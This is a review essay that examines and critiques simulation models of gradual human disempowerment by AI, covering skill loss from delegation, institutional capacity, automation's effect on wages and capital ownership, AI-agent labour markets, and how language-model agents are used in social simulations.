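In the averaged equations, the fully skilled state remains stable until *K* reaches 1, which seems to conflict with the earlier drop among the agents. Below that value, a population close enough to full skill always returns to it. As *K* rises, the dividing point moves towards the state of full skill and zero delegation, and merges with it at *K* = 1. From then on, even a fully skilled population that delegates only slightly will slide into dependence. Park and colleagues attribute the agents' earlier drop to random shocks, which push some agents over the boundary. Those agents' delegation then adds to the social pressure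 on the rest.

Noise is unlikely to be the main reason the agents collapse before *K* reaches 1, although it can have this effect. The skilled state stops being stable at *K* = 1, but the agents' threshold depends on where they start, and they start well short of full skill. In the printed equations, without noise, a population with skill 0.8 and delegation 0.1 recovers full skill if *K* is 0.7 but slides into dependence if *K* is 0.8. At *K* = 0.85, the dividing point is near skill 0.94 and delegation 0.09, so the agents start on the side that leads to dependence. The supplement also reports a threshold near 0.85 for both the agents and the averaged equations, and reports that the equations predict 46 to 152 per cent more loss of capability than the agents show. If noise were causing the early collapse, the noisy agents should lose more capability than the equations predict.

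The 0.85 threshold for AI capability (*K*) depends on how skilled people are when capable AI arrives and how much they already delegate. When the same equations start at a skill of 0.95 and a delegation level of 0.02, people stay near full skill until *K* is close to 1. Park and colleagues compare the threshold with the benchmark scores of AI models relative to human experts, and conclude that GPT-4 had reached about 0.86 in March 2023, but the starting conditions matter as much as the AI system's score. The runs also use a "scope" of 0.7, meant to be the share of tasks that AI can perform. Park and colleagues report that a broader scope lowers the threshold, but the printed equations don't include scope, so they don't show how.

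### Outages and compulsory practice

In the agent-based version, people keep more skill when AI is sometimes unavailable, because during an outage everyone does their own work and learns from it. With an AI capability of 0.9 and no outages, mean skill ends at 0.127. It ends at 0.16 if AI is unavailable in 5 per cent of steps, and at 0.346, or 2.7 times the level without outages, if AI is unavailable in 25 per cent. The effect is largest where forgetting is fast and AI can do most tasks.

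An outage does no harm in this model, because the model doesn't include output, customers or patients. A hospital that lost its diagnostic software a quarter of the time would train its doctors well but harm patients. Park and colleagues test planned practice, a safer version of the same idea, by requiring people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI. Mean skill is 0.159 without the rule (with outages in 5 per cent of steps) and 0.305 when the rule covers 20 per cent of tasks, an increase of 92 per cent.

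That percentage makes the policy look more effective than it is. The agents started with a skill of about 0.8, so even with one day of practice in five they lose more than 60 per cent of it. The paper's introduction describes such a rule as preserving most human capability, but its own figures contradict this. Mean skill passes 0.5 only when agents do 40 per cent of their tasks unaided. Raising the unaided share from zero to 10 per cent adds only about 0.06 to mean skill, while the steps from 20 to 30 and from 30 to 40 per cent add about 0.11 each, so a token requirement may achieve very little.

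People who stop practising one skill can spend the time on another, but this maintains their total capability only while there is something worthwhile that AI does badly. Park and colleagues test this with two skills and a shared budget of time. If AI can do only the first task and people put all the time they save into the second, their total capability ends up slightly higher than before. If AI can do both, both skills collapse however people divide their time.

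### How permanent is the loss?

Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as practically irreversible, and suggest that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. This conclusion depends on the constant *ε*. At zero skill and with no delegation, skill grows by *αε* per step, where *α* is the learning rate, which gives a timescale of 1/(*αε*). With *α* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.01, this is 1,000 steps. If *ε* were 0.1, it would be 100 steps. The structure of the model gives no reason to prefer either value, so the choice of *ε* alone changes the apparent permanence of the loss tenfold.

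Even these figures exaggerate the problem, because they are calculated as if learning stayed as slow as it is at the start. In the equation, learning speeds up as soon as there is some skill to build on. If people stop using AI altogether, skill climbs from 0 to 0.5 in about 46 steps when *ε* is 0.01 and in about 23 when it is 0.1. Each further tenfold cut in *ε* adds only about 23 steps. With the paper's standard learning rate of 0.05, recovery to 0.5 takes about 92 steps, not the 2,000 given in its supplement. This is no slower than forgetting, since a fully dependent population takes about 130 steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.01 at the standard forgetting rate of 0.03.

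In this model, people stay dependent mostly because of the delegation equation. As long as AI is available and far better than they are, they have no reason to do the work themselves, and someone who delegates everything learns nothing, whatever the value of *ε*. This suggests that a government should worry more about the incentive to delegate than about slow relearning. If so, a country that firmly decided to practise could recover fairly soon, whereas slow relearning would leave it helpless for generations even after it stopped delegating. During the recovery, however, it would have to accept much worse work while its competitors did not.

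Recovery may still be slow for reasons the equation leaves out. A surgeon who has lost a technique can relearn it from colleagues, but if nobody in the profession remembers it, there is no one to teach it. Park and colleagues recognise this difference and associate individual relearning with an *ε* of around 0.25 and institutional loss with 0.01. Their advice to maintain apprenticeships, documentation and training programmes is sensible. A model that represented teachers explicitly, so that learning depended on how many skilled people were left, would test that advice better.

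### Handing over work or sharing it

Both sets of equations assign each task to either the person or the machine. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, ask whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. They simulate 1,000 agents, each with six skills, facing tasks that require different combinations of those skills. Working alone improves the relevant skills about fifty times faster than working with AI, while repeated reliance on AI erodes them. The simulation withdraws the AI at regular intervals to measure what the agents can do unaided.

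Di Santi and Florida compare full delegation, minimal use of AI and a mixture of the two, with 20 random seeds for each condition. Full delegation performs exactly as well as the AI system alone and leaves people with very little skill. With minimal use, people keep their skills but, in one typical configuration, perform about 27 per cent worse than the better of the person and the AI would alone. The mixture falls in between. No arrangement outperforms the better of the two working alone, and preventing all skill loss does not change this. The team outperforms both only when Di Santi and Florida add a term through which a person's remaining skill directly improves the assisted result.

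The gain from teamwork appears when the modellers assume it, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate how often real teams achieve it. It does show an effect that the simpler equations leave out. If a skilled person gets more out of AI than an unskilled one, skill remains useful even when the AI system is better, and people have a reason to maintain it.

Under full delegation, the simulation's measured rate of change in unaided skill is −0.0004, far smaller than its variation between seeds, because skill has nearly vanished by then and has little left to lose. An organisation that began testing its staff late could also see almost no change and mistakenly conclude that AI was doing no harm.

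### An institution that can only decline

Institutions can also have skill, as when a ministry knows how to question the recommendations it receives. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models this skill as capacity, *C*, an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Capacity is closer to human influence than an individual's skill is. Sahoo makes clear that the model is aggregate, with one number for the whole institution, rather than agent-based.

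The argument begins with attention. AI systems that select information for engagement make visible crises seem more urgent than slow structural problems. Governments move money and experts to the crises, prevention work withers, and officials delegate more decisions because they are less able to make them. From one year to the next, capacity changes according to

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − *eD* − *aU*)

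where *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and *U* is 1 if the remaining capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The standard values are *e* = 0.08 for erosion through delegation and *a* = 0.09 for disuse. A second rule, which the paper leaves in general form, makes delegation rise as public outrage grows and as capacity falls. With full delegation and no use, the institution loses 17 per cent of its capacity each year and half of it in less than four years.

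Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years with the standard values, 40 to 50 years with slower erosion, and 8 to 12 years with faster erosion. Common safeguards, such as formal channels for contesting decisions, delay this point but do not change the endpoint. The endpoint is the same in all these cases, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

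But the printed update multiplies capacity by a number that is never greater than 1, so capacity can never grow. The simulated institution cannot rebuild it by hiring, training or learning from mistakes. If officials delegate even a small fixed share of decisions every year, capacity must approach zero, and the values of *e* and *a* determine only how fast. The result therefore does not show what would happen in an institution that rebuilds lost capacity.

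If recruitment and training restore a fixed 5 percentage points of capacity each year, capacity settles where gains equal losses, at 0.05 divided by the yearly loss rate. With the standard loss of 17 per cent, it settles at about 29 per cent of full capacity. With the slow-erosion values, which give a loss of 5 per cent, it stays at 100 per cent. The endpoint then depends on the parameters, so a test that varied them could be informative. Such a test cannot remove structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the equations themselves are right.

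In one of the paper's scenarios, capacity recovers after a redesign that combines protected budgets, compulsory human deliberation and barriers between political and economic power. The printed update rule cannot produce this recovery, so the scenario must rely on a rule that the paper does not state. This omission matters because the paper bases its policy advice on the comparison between failed safeguards and successful redesign. Protected budgets for long-term expertise may well be a good idea, but the simulation does not show that they succeed where other measures fail.

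### From individual skill to collective influence

People can lose skill without losing influence, or lose influence without losing skill. Most voters could not run a water company, but they can vote out a council that runs one badly. Excellent engineers have no influence over their country's power grid if nobody acts on their recommendations. The models of individual skill cannot distinguish loss of skill from loss of influence, because the people in them have no preferences about society's direction. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, for instance, an external evaluator decides what counts as good work, so there is no human preference to change when rerunning the simulation.

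Private habits can become a collective problem when people stop checking AI's work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a choice between verifying that work where necessary and accepting nearly all of it to save time. Suppose two analysts write reports that feed into each other's work. If both check, each gains 3. If neither checks, errors spread and each gains 1. If only one checks, that analyst gets 0 and the other gains 5 from working faster. Each analyst does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both analysts are rational.

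Hila also explains how people could become stuck there. The benefit to each user is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus for using the same methods as everyone else. Suppose effort is 1 and the bonus is half the share of people who have adopted the system. If quality drops from 0.9 to 0.6 as adoption spreads from 20 to 90 per cent, the benefit to each user still rises from 1.00 to 1.05, so users have slightly more reason to stay with the system even though its results have become worse.

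The dilemma disappears if careless people suffer the consequences of their own errors. An analyst who expects to lose her job over an unchecked mistake may be better off checking. Hila therefore describes two other possible outcomes, one in which a minority of users keep verifying and one in which institutions enforce standards for sources and disclosure. The paper is conceptual and runs no simulation, so it does not estimate which outcome is likely. Unlike the skill models, it accounts for the fact that a person can delegate a task and still check the result. Skill loss and failure to check then reinforce each other, because checking usually requires some of the skill that delegation erodes.

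Delegation can also help people reach shared goals. Han and colleagues review experiments on a collective-risk dilemma, in which members of a group contribute to a shared target and risk losing their remaining money if the group misses it. Groups reached the target more often when members chose or programmed an artificial agent to play for them. Committing to a plan in advance seems to stop people from retaliating when others give too little. In one evolutionary model, where successful strategies spread because others adopt them, people could either delegate or play for themselves, and choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run.

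Despite the success in these experiments, gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. In other experiments reviewed by Han and colleagues, people were more willing to cheat through an agent, especially when they could leave the dishonesty implicit. In another evolutionary model, the adapting population cooperated less when it regarded the artificial agents as sufficiently cooperative, because it could exploit them. Whether delegation helps a group therefore depends on the agents' design and on who benefits.

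A model of local budgeting addresses influence more directly. Residents vote repeatedly on how to spend public money, and artificial delegates that have learned the voting habits of absent residents vote in their place. The results resemble those of a full turnout, and minorities get their way more regularly than when absent residents go unrepresented. Absent residents gain influence by delegating, without needing expertise in budgeting. But if a resident changes her mind and her delegate does not learn of it, the delegate will keep voting for what she used to want. Her vote will still count, but the outcome will no longer respond to her current wishes.

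These evolutionary models leave out the loss of skill, and the skill models leave out collective decisions. A model that combined them would also have to track who retains the skill. A mean skill of 0.16 could describe a population in which everyone has very little skill, or one in which 16 per cent of people are fully competent and the rest have none. The first population could not oversee its AI systems, but the second might have more than enough inspectors, engineers and auditors to do so, if the others could choose them, trust them and act on their warnings.

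## Simulating wages, ownership and AI income across an economy

People can lose their income without losing any of their skills. If firms replace half their staff with software, the money that paid those wages goes to someone else, and the later effects depend on who receives it and what they buy. Economy-wide simulations can trace these effects, which a model of one learner or one ministry cannot do. They report wages and ownership, which are indirect measures of human influence, because people with no wages or property have fewer ways to exert it.

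Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models 2,000 households over 600 periods as robots and AI take over most tasks. The model is stock-flow consistent, meaning that every payment is someone's receipt and every financial asset is someone's liability. Caiani and colleagues combined this accounting rule with many interacting agents in *Agent based-stock flow consistent macroeconomics* (2016), which Wossnig treats as the benchmark for such models. Carvalho and Di Guilmi used the same approach to study job losses from technology in *Technological unemployment and income inequality* (2020), where inequality arises through incomes and credit. Wossnig looks instead at who owns the automated capital. The model leaves out bank lending and the crises it can cause, and has only one firm, one government and one foreign sector, so households are its only large population of agents.

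### One period, with the accounts

In an invented example of one period, firms start with machines and buildings worth 300. Households own three quarters of the firms' shares, and foreign owners hold the rest. The firms produce goods worth 100 and wear out 30 of their capital. They pay 50 in wages and 12 to a foreign company to license its AI. Wossnig calls this fee the AI rent, meaning what the owner of an AI model can charge beyond the cost of providing the service. Subtracting the worn-out capital, wages and AI rent leaves a profit of 8, of which households receive 6 and foreign owners 2.

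The government now collects 16 in tax from households, spends 10 on public services and pays out the other 6 as a universal basic income. After tax and the basic income, households have 46 and spend 44 of it. Since they and the government have used 54 of the 100 goods, firms install the remaining 46 as new machinery. Thirty of these replace worn-out machines, so the capital stock grows by 16, and firms issue new shares worth 16 against it. Households buy 2 of these with their savings, and the foreign owners buy 14 with the fees and dividends they received.

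Suppose that households also hold 20 of government bonds, leaving interest aside. The balance sheet at the end of the period is then:

| | Households | Firms | Government | Foreign owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | | 316 | | | 316 |
| Bonds and deposits | 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares | 227 | −316 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Net worth | 247 | 0 | −20 | 89 | 316 |

Firms owe their whole capital stock to their shareholders, so their own net worth is zero. Wossnig's program checks in every period that bonds and deposits sum to zero and that everyone's net worth adds up to the real capital. These checks catch mistakes that are easy to make in an informal argument. A universal income not funded by taxes appears as growing government debt, and a foreign company's fees appear as that company's assets. Here the foreign share of capital has risen from 25 to 28 per cent in one period, although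 no household sold any shares. But balanced books are no evidence that the people in the model behave realistically, since the books of an unrealistic model can also balance.

Households become unequal because some, by luck, earn higher returns on their shares than others, and the same households tend to do well for many periods in a row. Wossnig takes the spread of returns from published data. A few households die each period and poorer newcomers replace them, which stops wealth from concentrating without limit.

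### How automation divides income

Wages depend on the production function, the formula that turns labour and capital into output. Without its productivity terms, Wossnig's simplest version is

*Y* = [(1 − *I*)^(1/*e*) *L*^((*e* − 1)/*e*) + *I*^(1/*e*) *K*^((*e* − 1)/*e*)]^(*e*/(*e* − 1))

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *I* is the share of tasks that machines perform. The elasticity of substitution, *e*, measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when relative costs change. If it is 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital makes firms use about 5 per cent less labour per unit of capital. The formula then reduces to *Y* = 1/[(1 − *I*)²/*L* + *I*²/*K*], and the labour share is

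[(1 − *I*)²/*L*] / [(1 − *I*)²/*L* + *I*²/*K*]

With one unit of labour, it gives the following results.

| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Labour share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 1.9 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 3 | 3.6 | 57% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 27% | 7.3 |

From the first row to the second, workers lose a large part of their share but earn slightly more. In the third row, their wages collapse. In the fourth, machines still do 90 per cent of tasks, but there are ten times as many machines, and wages are four times what they were at 30 per cent automation. The economy needs both kinds of task, so when machines are plentiful, the few tasks that only people can do become scarce and expensive.

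This recovery depends on the assumed elasticity. Wossnig sets *e* to 0.6, and the same tenfold increase in capital then raises the labour share at 90 per cent automation from about 5 to 20 per cent. If *e* is 2, so that firms swap labour for capital easily, the increase cuts the share from 16 to 6 per cent. Economists disagree about whether the true value is above or below 1, and it may change as AI changes what firms do.

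### When wages hold up

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the outcome for wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Their model has one representative household and no interacting agents, but it gives unusually clear conditions for wages to avoid collapse. They split work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs to do the task. The complexity of the tasks that machines can do rises at a fixed rate. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can. If complexity has no limit, some work always remains for people.

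In Wossnig's formula, people do only the tasks that machines cannot do, so at 90 per cent automation they all work on the remaining tenth. Korinek and Suh's model also lets people do automated tasks alongside the machines, and they start to do so once their wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. With three units of capital and the same elasticity of 0.5, that happens at 75 per cent automation. The wage is 1 before any automation, peaks at 2.25 when machines do half the tasks, returns to 1 at 75 per cent and stays there. At 90 per cent automation, the labour share is 25 per cent, seven times what Wossnig's formula gives.

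Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, machines take over a constant fraction of them each period, and wages rise forever. In the two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Output grows around ten times faster than in the first scenario, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse, but recover once enough capital has built up, much as they do between the last two rows of the table above. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, which summarises these scenarios, warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it never becomes complete.

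Several extensions of the model change the outlook for workers. A shortage of something nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, holds back growth and hurts wage prospects. When workers differ in skill, automation can devalue most people's labor while a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation also helps workers, though the economy gives up a growing fraction of output.

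Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the only chart in Kulveit and colleagues' paper to the 20-year AGI scenario. Nottingham at first hoped that people could stay in the more favourable scenario by taking on ever more complex work, but dropped the idea after the economist Phil Trammell pointed out that high wages are themselves a reason to automate. This is a serious objection to the optimistic scenario. In Korinek and Suh's model, the frontier advances at the same speed whatever the remaining workers are paid, and in Wossnig's, automation also follows a fixed schedule, so neither captures this incentive. A model in which firms directed research at their largest wage bills could show the labour share falling even with an endless supply of new tasks.

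Neither model gives much detail on which workers lose. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 workers with characteristics drawn from Chinese statistics. A language model chooses whether each worker retrains, changes occupation, stays put or leaves, and fixed rules determine the consequences. The gap between the top and bottom tenths of earners keeps widening, though education subsidies for low earners partly offset this. The rules make some widening very likely. A successful upgrade raises a worker's wage by 21 per cent and resisting change cuts it by 25 per cent, so two workers who began on equal pay can be 61 per cent apart after one round. Other language models produced the same pattern, but with the same payoffs. This simulation has no financial market either, so nobody in it can live on income from shares in AI.

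### Who ends up owning the capital

Wossnig first runs a version with a single kind of automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Without a government, the coefficient for household wealth settles at about 0.63. A 2 per cent wealth tax brings it down to about 0.15, whereas an income tax that funds a universal basic income leaves it at 0.58. The first percentage point of wealth tax produces most of the reduction, and rates of 3 or 5 per cent reduce inequality no further than 2 per cent does.

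The fall in the Gini coefficient to 0.15 is probably larger than any real tax could achieve. In the model, households hand shares to the state at book value (the recorded cost of the capital), so heavy taxation never depresses share prices or forces anyone to sell at a loss. Wossnig therefore calls the size of the effect an upper bound. The results also depend on the assumed spread of returns, because widening it from 3 to 7 percentage points raises the untaxed Gini from 0.44 to 0.75. The coefficient also measures only what households own. Under the wealth tax, the state gradually acquires most of the shares, so ownership becomes more equal among households but highly concentrated in government. Whether this gives people more influence depends on how well they control that government, which the model does not include.

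A second version separates robots from AI. Competition drives the return on robots towards zero, but a foreign company owns the AI and collects rent on it. Wossnig sets the rent at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about an eighth of total output. The company uses the rent to buy shares, as in the invented period above, and its share of the country's capital settles near 70 per cent. In the version without the rent, foreign owners who start with 60 per cent of the capital end up with less than 5 per cent after about 170 periods, because domestic savers and the state buy most of the new shares.

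The 70 per cent figure also depends on a closure assumption, one of the rules that make the model's accounts add up. The country doesn't trade goods, so the foreign company can spend its rent only on the country's assets. Wossnig relaxes this rule and separately lets the rent grow.

| Assumption about the rent | Rent as a share of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Constant markup, all reinvested | about 1/8 | about 70% |
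| Markup rises with automation, all reinvested | about 1/4 | 82% |
| AI takes over a growing share of production, with or without a rising markup, all reinvested | 1/5 to nearly 1/2 | 95–99% |
| Constant markup, all taken home as goods | about 1/8 | 0% |

In the last case the country keeps its capital but has less of it, and output is roughly 25 to 30 per cent lower than if the company had reinvested. Wossnig calls the constant-rent results a floor, because the rent is more likely to rise than to fall. That may be fair for the rent, but it is misleading for ownership. Wossnig's central estimate is that the company would take about half of the rent home, which puts foreign ownership below 70 per cent. Competition from free AI models could also shrink the rent. In the appendix, Wossnig more carefully treats 70 per cent as one end of a range.

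Taxes change the outcome if they apply to the rent. A 15 per cent tax on income from robots lowers foreign ownership only to 64 per cent. A 10 per cent levy on AI revenue lowers it to 51 per cent, and a 30 per cent charge on licence fees, which the government pays out to residents, lowers it to 40 per cent. In a country that owns the AI, the rent stays in the country and makes wealth less equal, with a Gini of about 0.60 compared with 0.54 in the country that pays the rent abroad. The ranking of the taxes stays the same across a wide range of rents, so it is more reliable than any of the percentages.

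Another closure assumption is that output always equals what the economy is able to produce, so workers who lose their wages never cause a slump by spending less. Wossnig does add unemployment, but only by re-expressing wages already lost as lost jobs. The resulting rate ranges from 10–20 per cent to nearly half the workforce, depending on how many new tasks appear. By contrast, New Consensus' *CrashLab*, a simulator with a planned full scale of a million households and 50,000 firms, centres on a spiral in which layoffs reduce spending and lower spending causes more layoffs. The project page describes the model but reports no results, so the two approaches cannot yet be compared.

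None of these figures measures human influence, and Wossnig's model cannot measure it without changes. A modeller could test for influence by changing what people want, for example from data centres to hospitals, and rerunning the economy to see whether production follows. Wossnig's model does not allow this test because it has only one good.

### Would owning capital keep people in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that owning capital would be enough for humanity to keep its power. If human labour loses its value, the critic argues, all income will come from capital, which people own and AI systems can invest for them. If AI workers earn wages, competition will push their pay down to the cost of running them, because anyone who wants more of them only needs more computing power. They would then have nothing left to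 save, and if they did earn more, governments could tax it. The critic accepts the real danger that a small group of people might end up with most of the power, but sees no reason why humanity as a whole would lose it.

Kulveit replied in the comments that it is hard to hold a share of everything while the economy is changing radically. Kulveit added that property rights and taxes depend on the state, so people would have to rely on it more than they do now. The critic asked why, since property already depends on the state. Another commenter answered that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner whose pension is stolen may starve. The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A third commenter objected that such barriers keep out AI systems at least as much as people, and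 the critic added that the barriers would concentrate economic power among the people allowed to invest.

More fundamentally, Kulveit argues that an owner in name may have as little say as Duvenaud's figurehead monarch. The British tax authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer controls how much it collects or what happens to the money. One commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since it took a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king. This objection weakens the analogy as an account of gradual change, but not as an example of ownership without control.

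The critic would easily win the argument using Wossnig's balance sheet, because it has no column for AI systems, so people, firms and governments own everything in it by construction. It also assumes that domestic shareholders receive the AI rent in proportion to all the shares they hold. When the country owns the AI, the whole shareholding class therefore benefits, and the richest 1 per cent gain no extra share of wealth. If most people cannot buy shares in the leading AI companies, the gains would be far more concentrated.

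Even with an extra column, the answer would depend on what counts as income. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which AI workers earn 60 and people receive 40 as profit. The AI workers spend all their pay on chips and electricity and save nothing. People therefore own everything, as the critic predicts, yet three fifths of production goes into running AI systems. The critic replies that people who control all the spare income will support this only as far as it is useful to them. That may be true, but it is a claim about control, and we can't test it with figures on ownership.

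A simulation could test the critic's claim by recording who owns each asset separately from who decides how to use it. The modeller would then change what the owners want and check whether the AI systems managing their money act differently. If they do, the critic is right about those owners. The dispute matters much less for people who own nothing, because both sides expect them to lose economic power.

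### A labour market for AI workers

The critic's argument also assumes that competition keeps AI workers poor. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulate a market in which this could begin to be tested. Their model, AI-Work, resembles a website for freelancers, except that all the workers are AI agents. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or spends its time training a skill. Clients see its price and reputation but not its actual skill. In the standard version they score a bid as

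reputation^0.6 / price^0.4

with the price given as a fraction of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 can therefore match a rival with 0.8 that asks for the full budget only by offering to work for 49 per cent of it.

A human freelancer with the best reputation soon runs out of hours, so the next job goes to someone else. An AI agent can take several jobs at once because its operator can run more copies of it. Doing those jobs well keeps its reputation high, which wins it more jobs. When there is only one type of job and agents can accept many at a time, a single agent can dominate the whole market. The Gini coefficient for the distribution of work falls from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because reputation in one skill doesn't carry over to another and other agents can specialise.

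These results support both sides of the dispute. When agents could see earlier winning prices, they undercut each other, and late in the runs the average winning bid fell from 71 to 61 per cent of the client's budget, as the critic would expect. But an agent that dominates a market has a lasting advantage, and the critic's opponents argue that such agents could earn more than their running costs and invest the difference. AI-Work cannot show which effect is stronger, because its agents pay nothing for computing and no new agents enter when profits are high.

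Chiu and colleagues checked the model against two broad regularities found in real data. Output falls as unemployment rises (Okun's law), and unemployment is low when vacancies are high (the Beveridge curve). The model reproduced both, with fitted curves explaining 43.6 per cent of the variation for Okun's law and 84.3 per cent for the Beveridge curve.

The agents in this test chose their actions at random. They did not want money, learn from losing bids or respond to prices, yet they still reproduced two of the best-known regularities in labour economics. This is probably because Chiu and colleagues varied the number of agents and the supply of jobs between runs. When jobs are scarce, many agents are idle and few vacancies stay open, and when jobs are plentiful the reverse is true, regardless of how the agents make decisions. Chiu and colleagues present the results as a sanity check on the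 direction of the relationships, not as calibration, and the test is adequate for that purpose. But because random behaviour can pass it, the test does not support any particular account of how workers or AI systems make decisions, and other models of AI and work often rely on the same two regularities.

### The border with the human economy

AI-Work is sealed off from the real economy, so nobody's rent or wages depend on what happens in it. Real AI agents, however, will also buy from people, sell to them and compete with them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets of AI agents by whether they arise by design or by accident, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events in the agent market and the human economy affect each other. They expect that, without deliberate action, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by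 accident.

The main danger they see in permeability is that a crisis in the agent economy could spread to the human one. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, and agents that negotiate and trade everywhere could cause similar collapses among ordinary businesses. The danger grows with the share of people's income that comes from the agent economy. If its activity fell by half, people who drew 5 per cent of their income from it would at first lose 2.5 per cent of their income, and people who drew 60 per cent would lose 30 per cent. Unequal access is another risk, because more capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals for their users, and the differences would add up over many negotiations.

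A separate currency for AI agents could act as a partial barrier between their economy and the human one. Agents would trade with each other in their own money, and people could regulate its exchange for dollars or euros. Tomašev and colleagues, who propose the idea but do not simulate it, concede that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so any barrier has to let something through. Its effect on human influence depends mainly on whether people could still restrict the exchange after they had come to depend on it. How much passes through the barrier depends on everyone's choices together, and no single actor controls it, so a firm that kept its own agents behind the barrier would be at a disadvantage while its competitors traded freely. A government could probably set up the barrier much more easily before firms relied on crossing it.

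## Language-model agents standing for people and for AI systems

Language-model agents can bargain over pay, fall for a sales pitch or decide that a machine's advice is bad, unlike the households in Wossnig's economy, which save and spend by formula. Modellers can use them to play people, AI systems or both at once. When they play both, the simulated person and the simulated machine may be the same language model with different instructions, which makes it hard to tell whether a result reflects how people and AI would deal with each other or only how that model tends to behave.

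### How an agent makes a decision

Suppose a simulated bakery owner has sold out by noon three days in a row. The program that runs the simulation first writes a description of her situation, including the time, her cash, the empty shelves, her assistant's wage and the actions open to her. It then searches her memory, which holds short records of what has happened to her, and adds the entries that seem most useful. The language model receives all this with a description of who she is, and outputs one of the allowed actions, such as raising the assistant's pay by 10 per cent. The program then checks that she owns the bakery and can afford the raise, changes the wage and adds the event to her memory.

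Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Shachi*, a framework for building such simulations, write the loop as three formulas. In slightly simpler notation, they are:

*O* = *f*(*W*, *i*)

*A* ~ *π*(*O*, *M*; *C*)

*W*(next) = *T*(*W*, all agents' actions)

*W* is the state of the world and *O* is what agent *i* observes of it. *M* is the agent's memory, *C* is the fixed description of its character, and *A* is its action. The language model is part of *π*, while *f* and *T* are usually ordinary code that the modeller can read and test. The sign ~ means that *π* gives probabilities rather than a single answer, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently in another run.

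Before acting, the owner might look up a rival's prices. Kuroki and colleagues call this a tool call, which returns information without advancing the simulated clock. Agents also send messages through the simulated world. If the owner makes her assistant an offer, the program adds it to the assistant's next observation, so the modeller can record, delay or block any conversation.

Agents can break a rule stated in their prompt but not one enforced by the program. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) told their agents not to steal, but the agents could still do it. The program blocked the same agents from voting anywhere but the town hall, whatever they argued. Anyone simulating a loss of human influence has to choose between these two kinds of rule for each human right. If the program makes it impossible to take property, for example, the model treats property rights as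 fixed, which is what Douglas complained about.

Memory can be very simple. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under scarcity, each agent's prompt contains its last ten rounds. Longer simulations need a way to choose among thousands of records. A common method scores each one for how recent, important and relevant it is, then adds the scores. The bakery owner's memory of an assistant who quit over pay might score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9. That is higher than the total of 1.3 for a customer's compliment this morning, which scores 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2. Records that score too low are left out of the prompt, so they have no effect on what she does.

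That method comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a small simulated town. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes how the program recorded each agent's experiences and conversations, and how the agent used this record to form broader reflections and to plan. Concordia, released later in 2023 by Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues, added a game master, which decides what happens when an agent describes an action in its own words, so agents can take actions that nobody listed in advance. But if the game master is a language model, it may let an agent spend money it does not have.

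### Free choices inside fixed rules

Many economic simulations use a hybrid design, in which language models make the strategic choices and fixed rules run the markets and calculate the scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to the market for AI systems. Language models play organisations, including six AI developers that divide their budgets each month between research, safety and product work. Ordinary code turns that spending into capabilities, test scores and sales. The 51 groups of customers also follow rules. The study measures the gap between the developers' published test scores and how well their systems meet customers' needs. Keeping test questions and their weighting secret narrowed this gap on most tests but widened it on a few.

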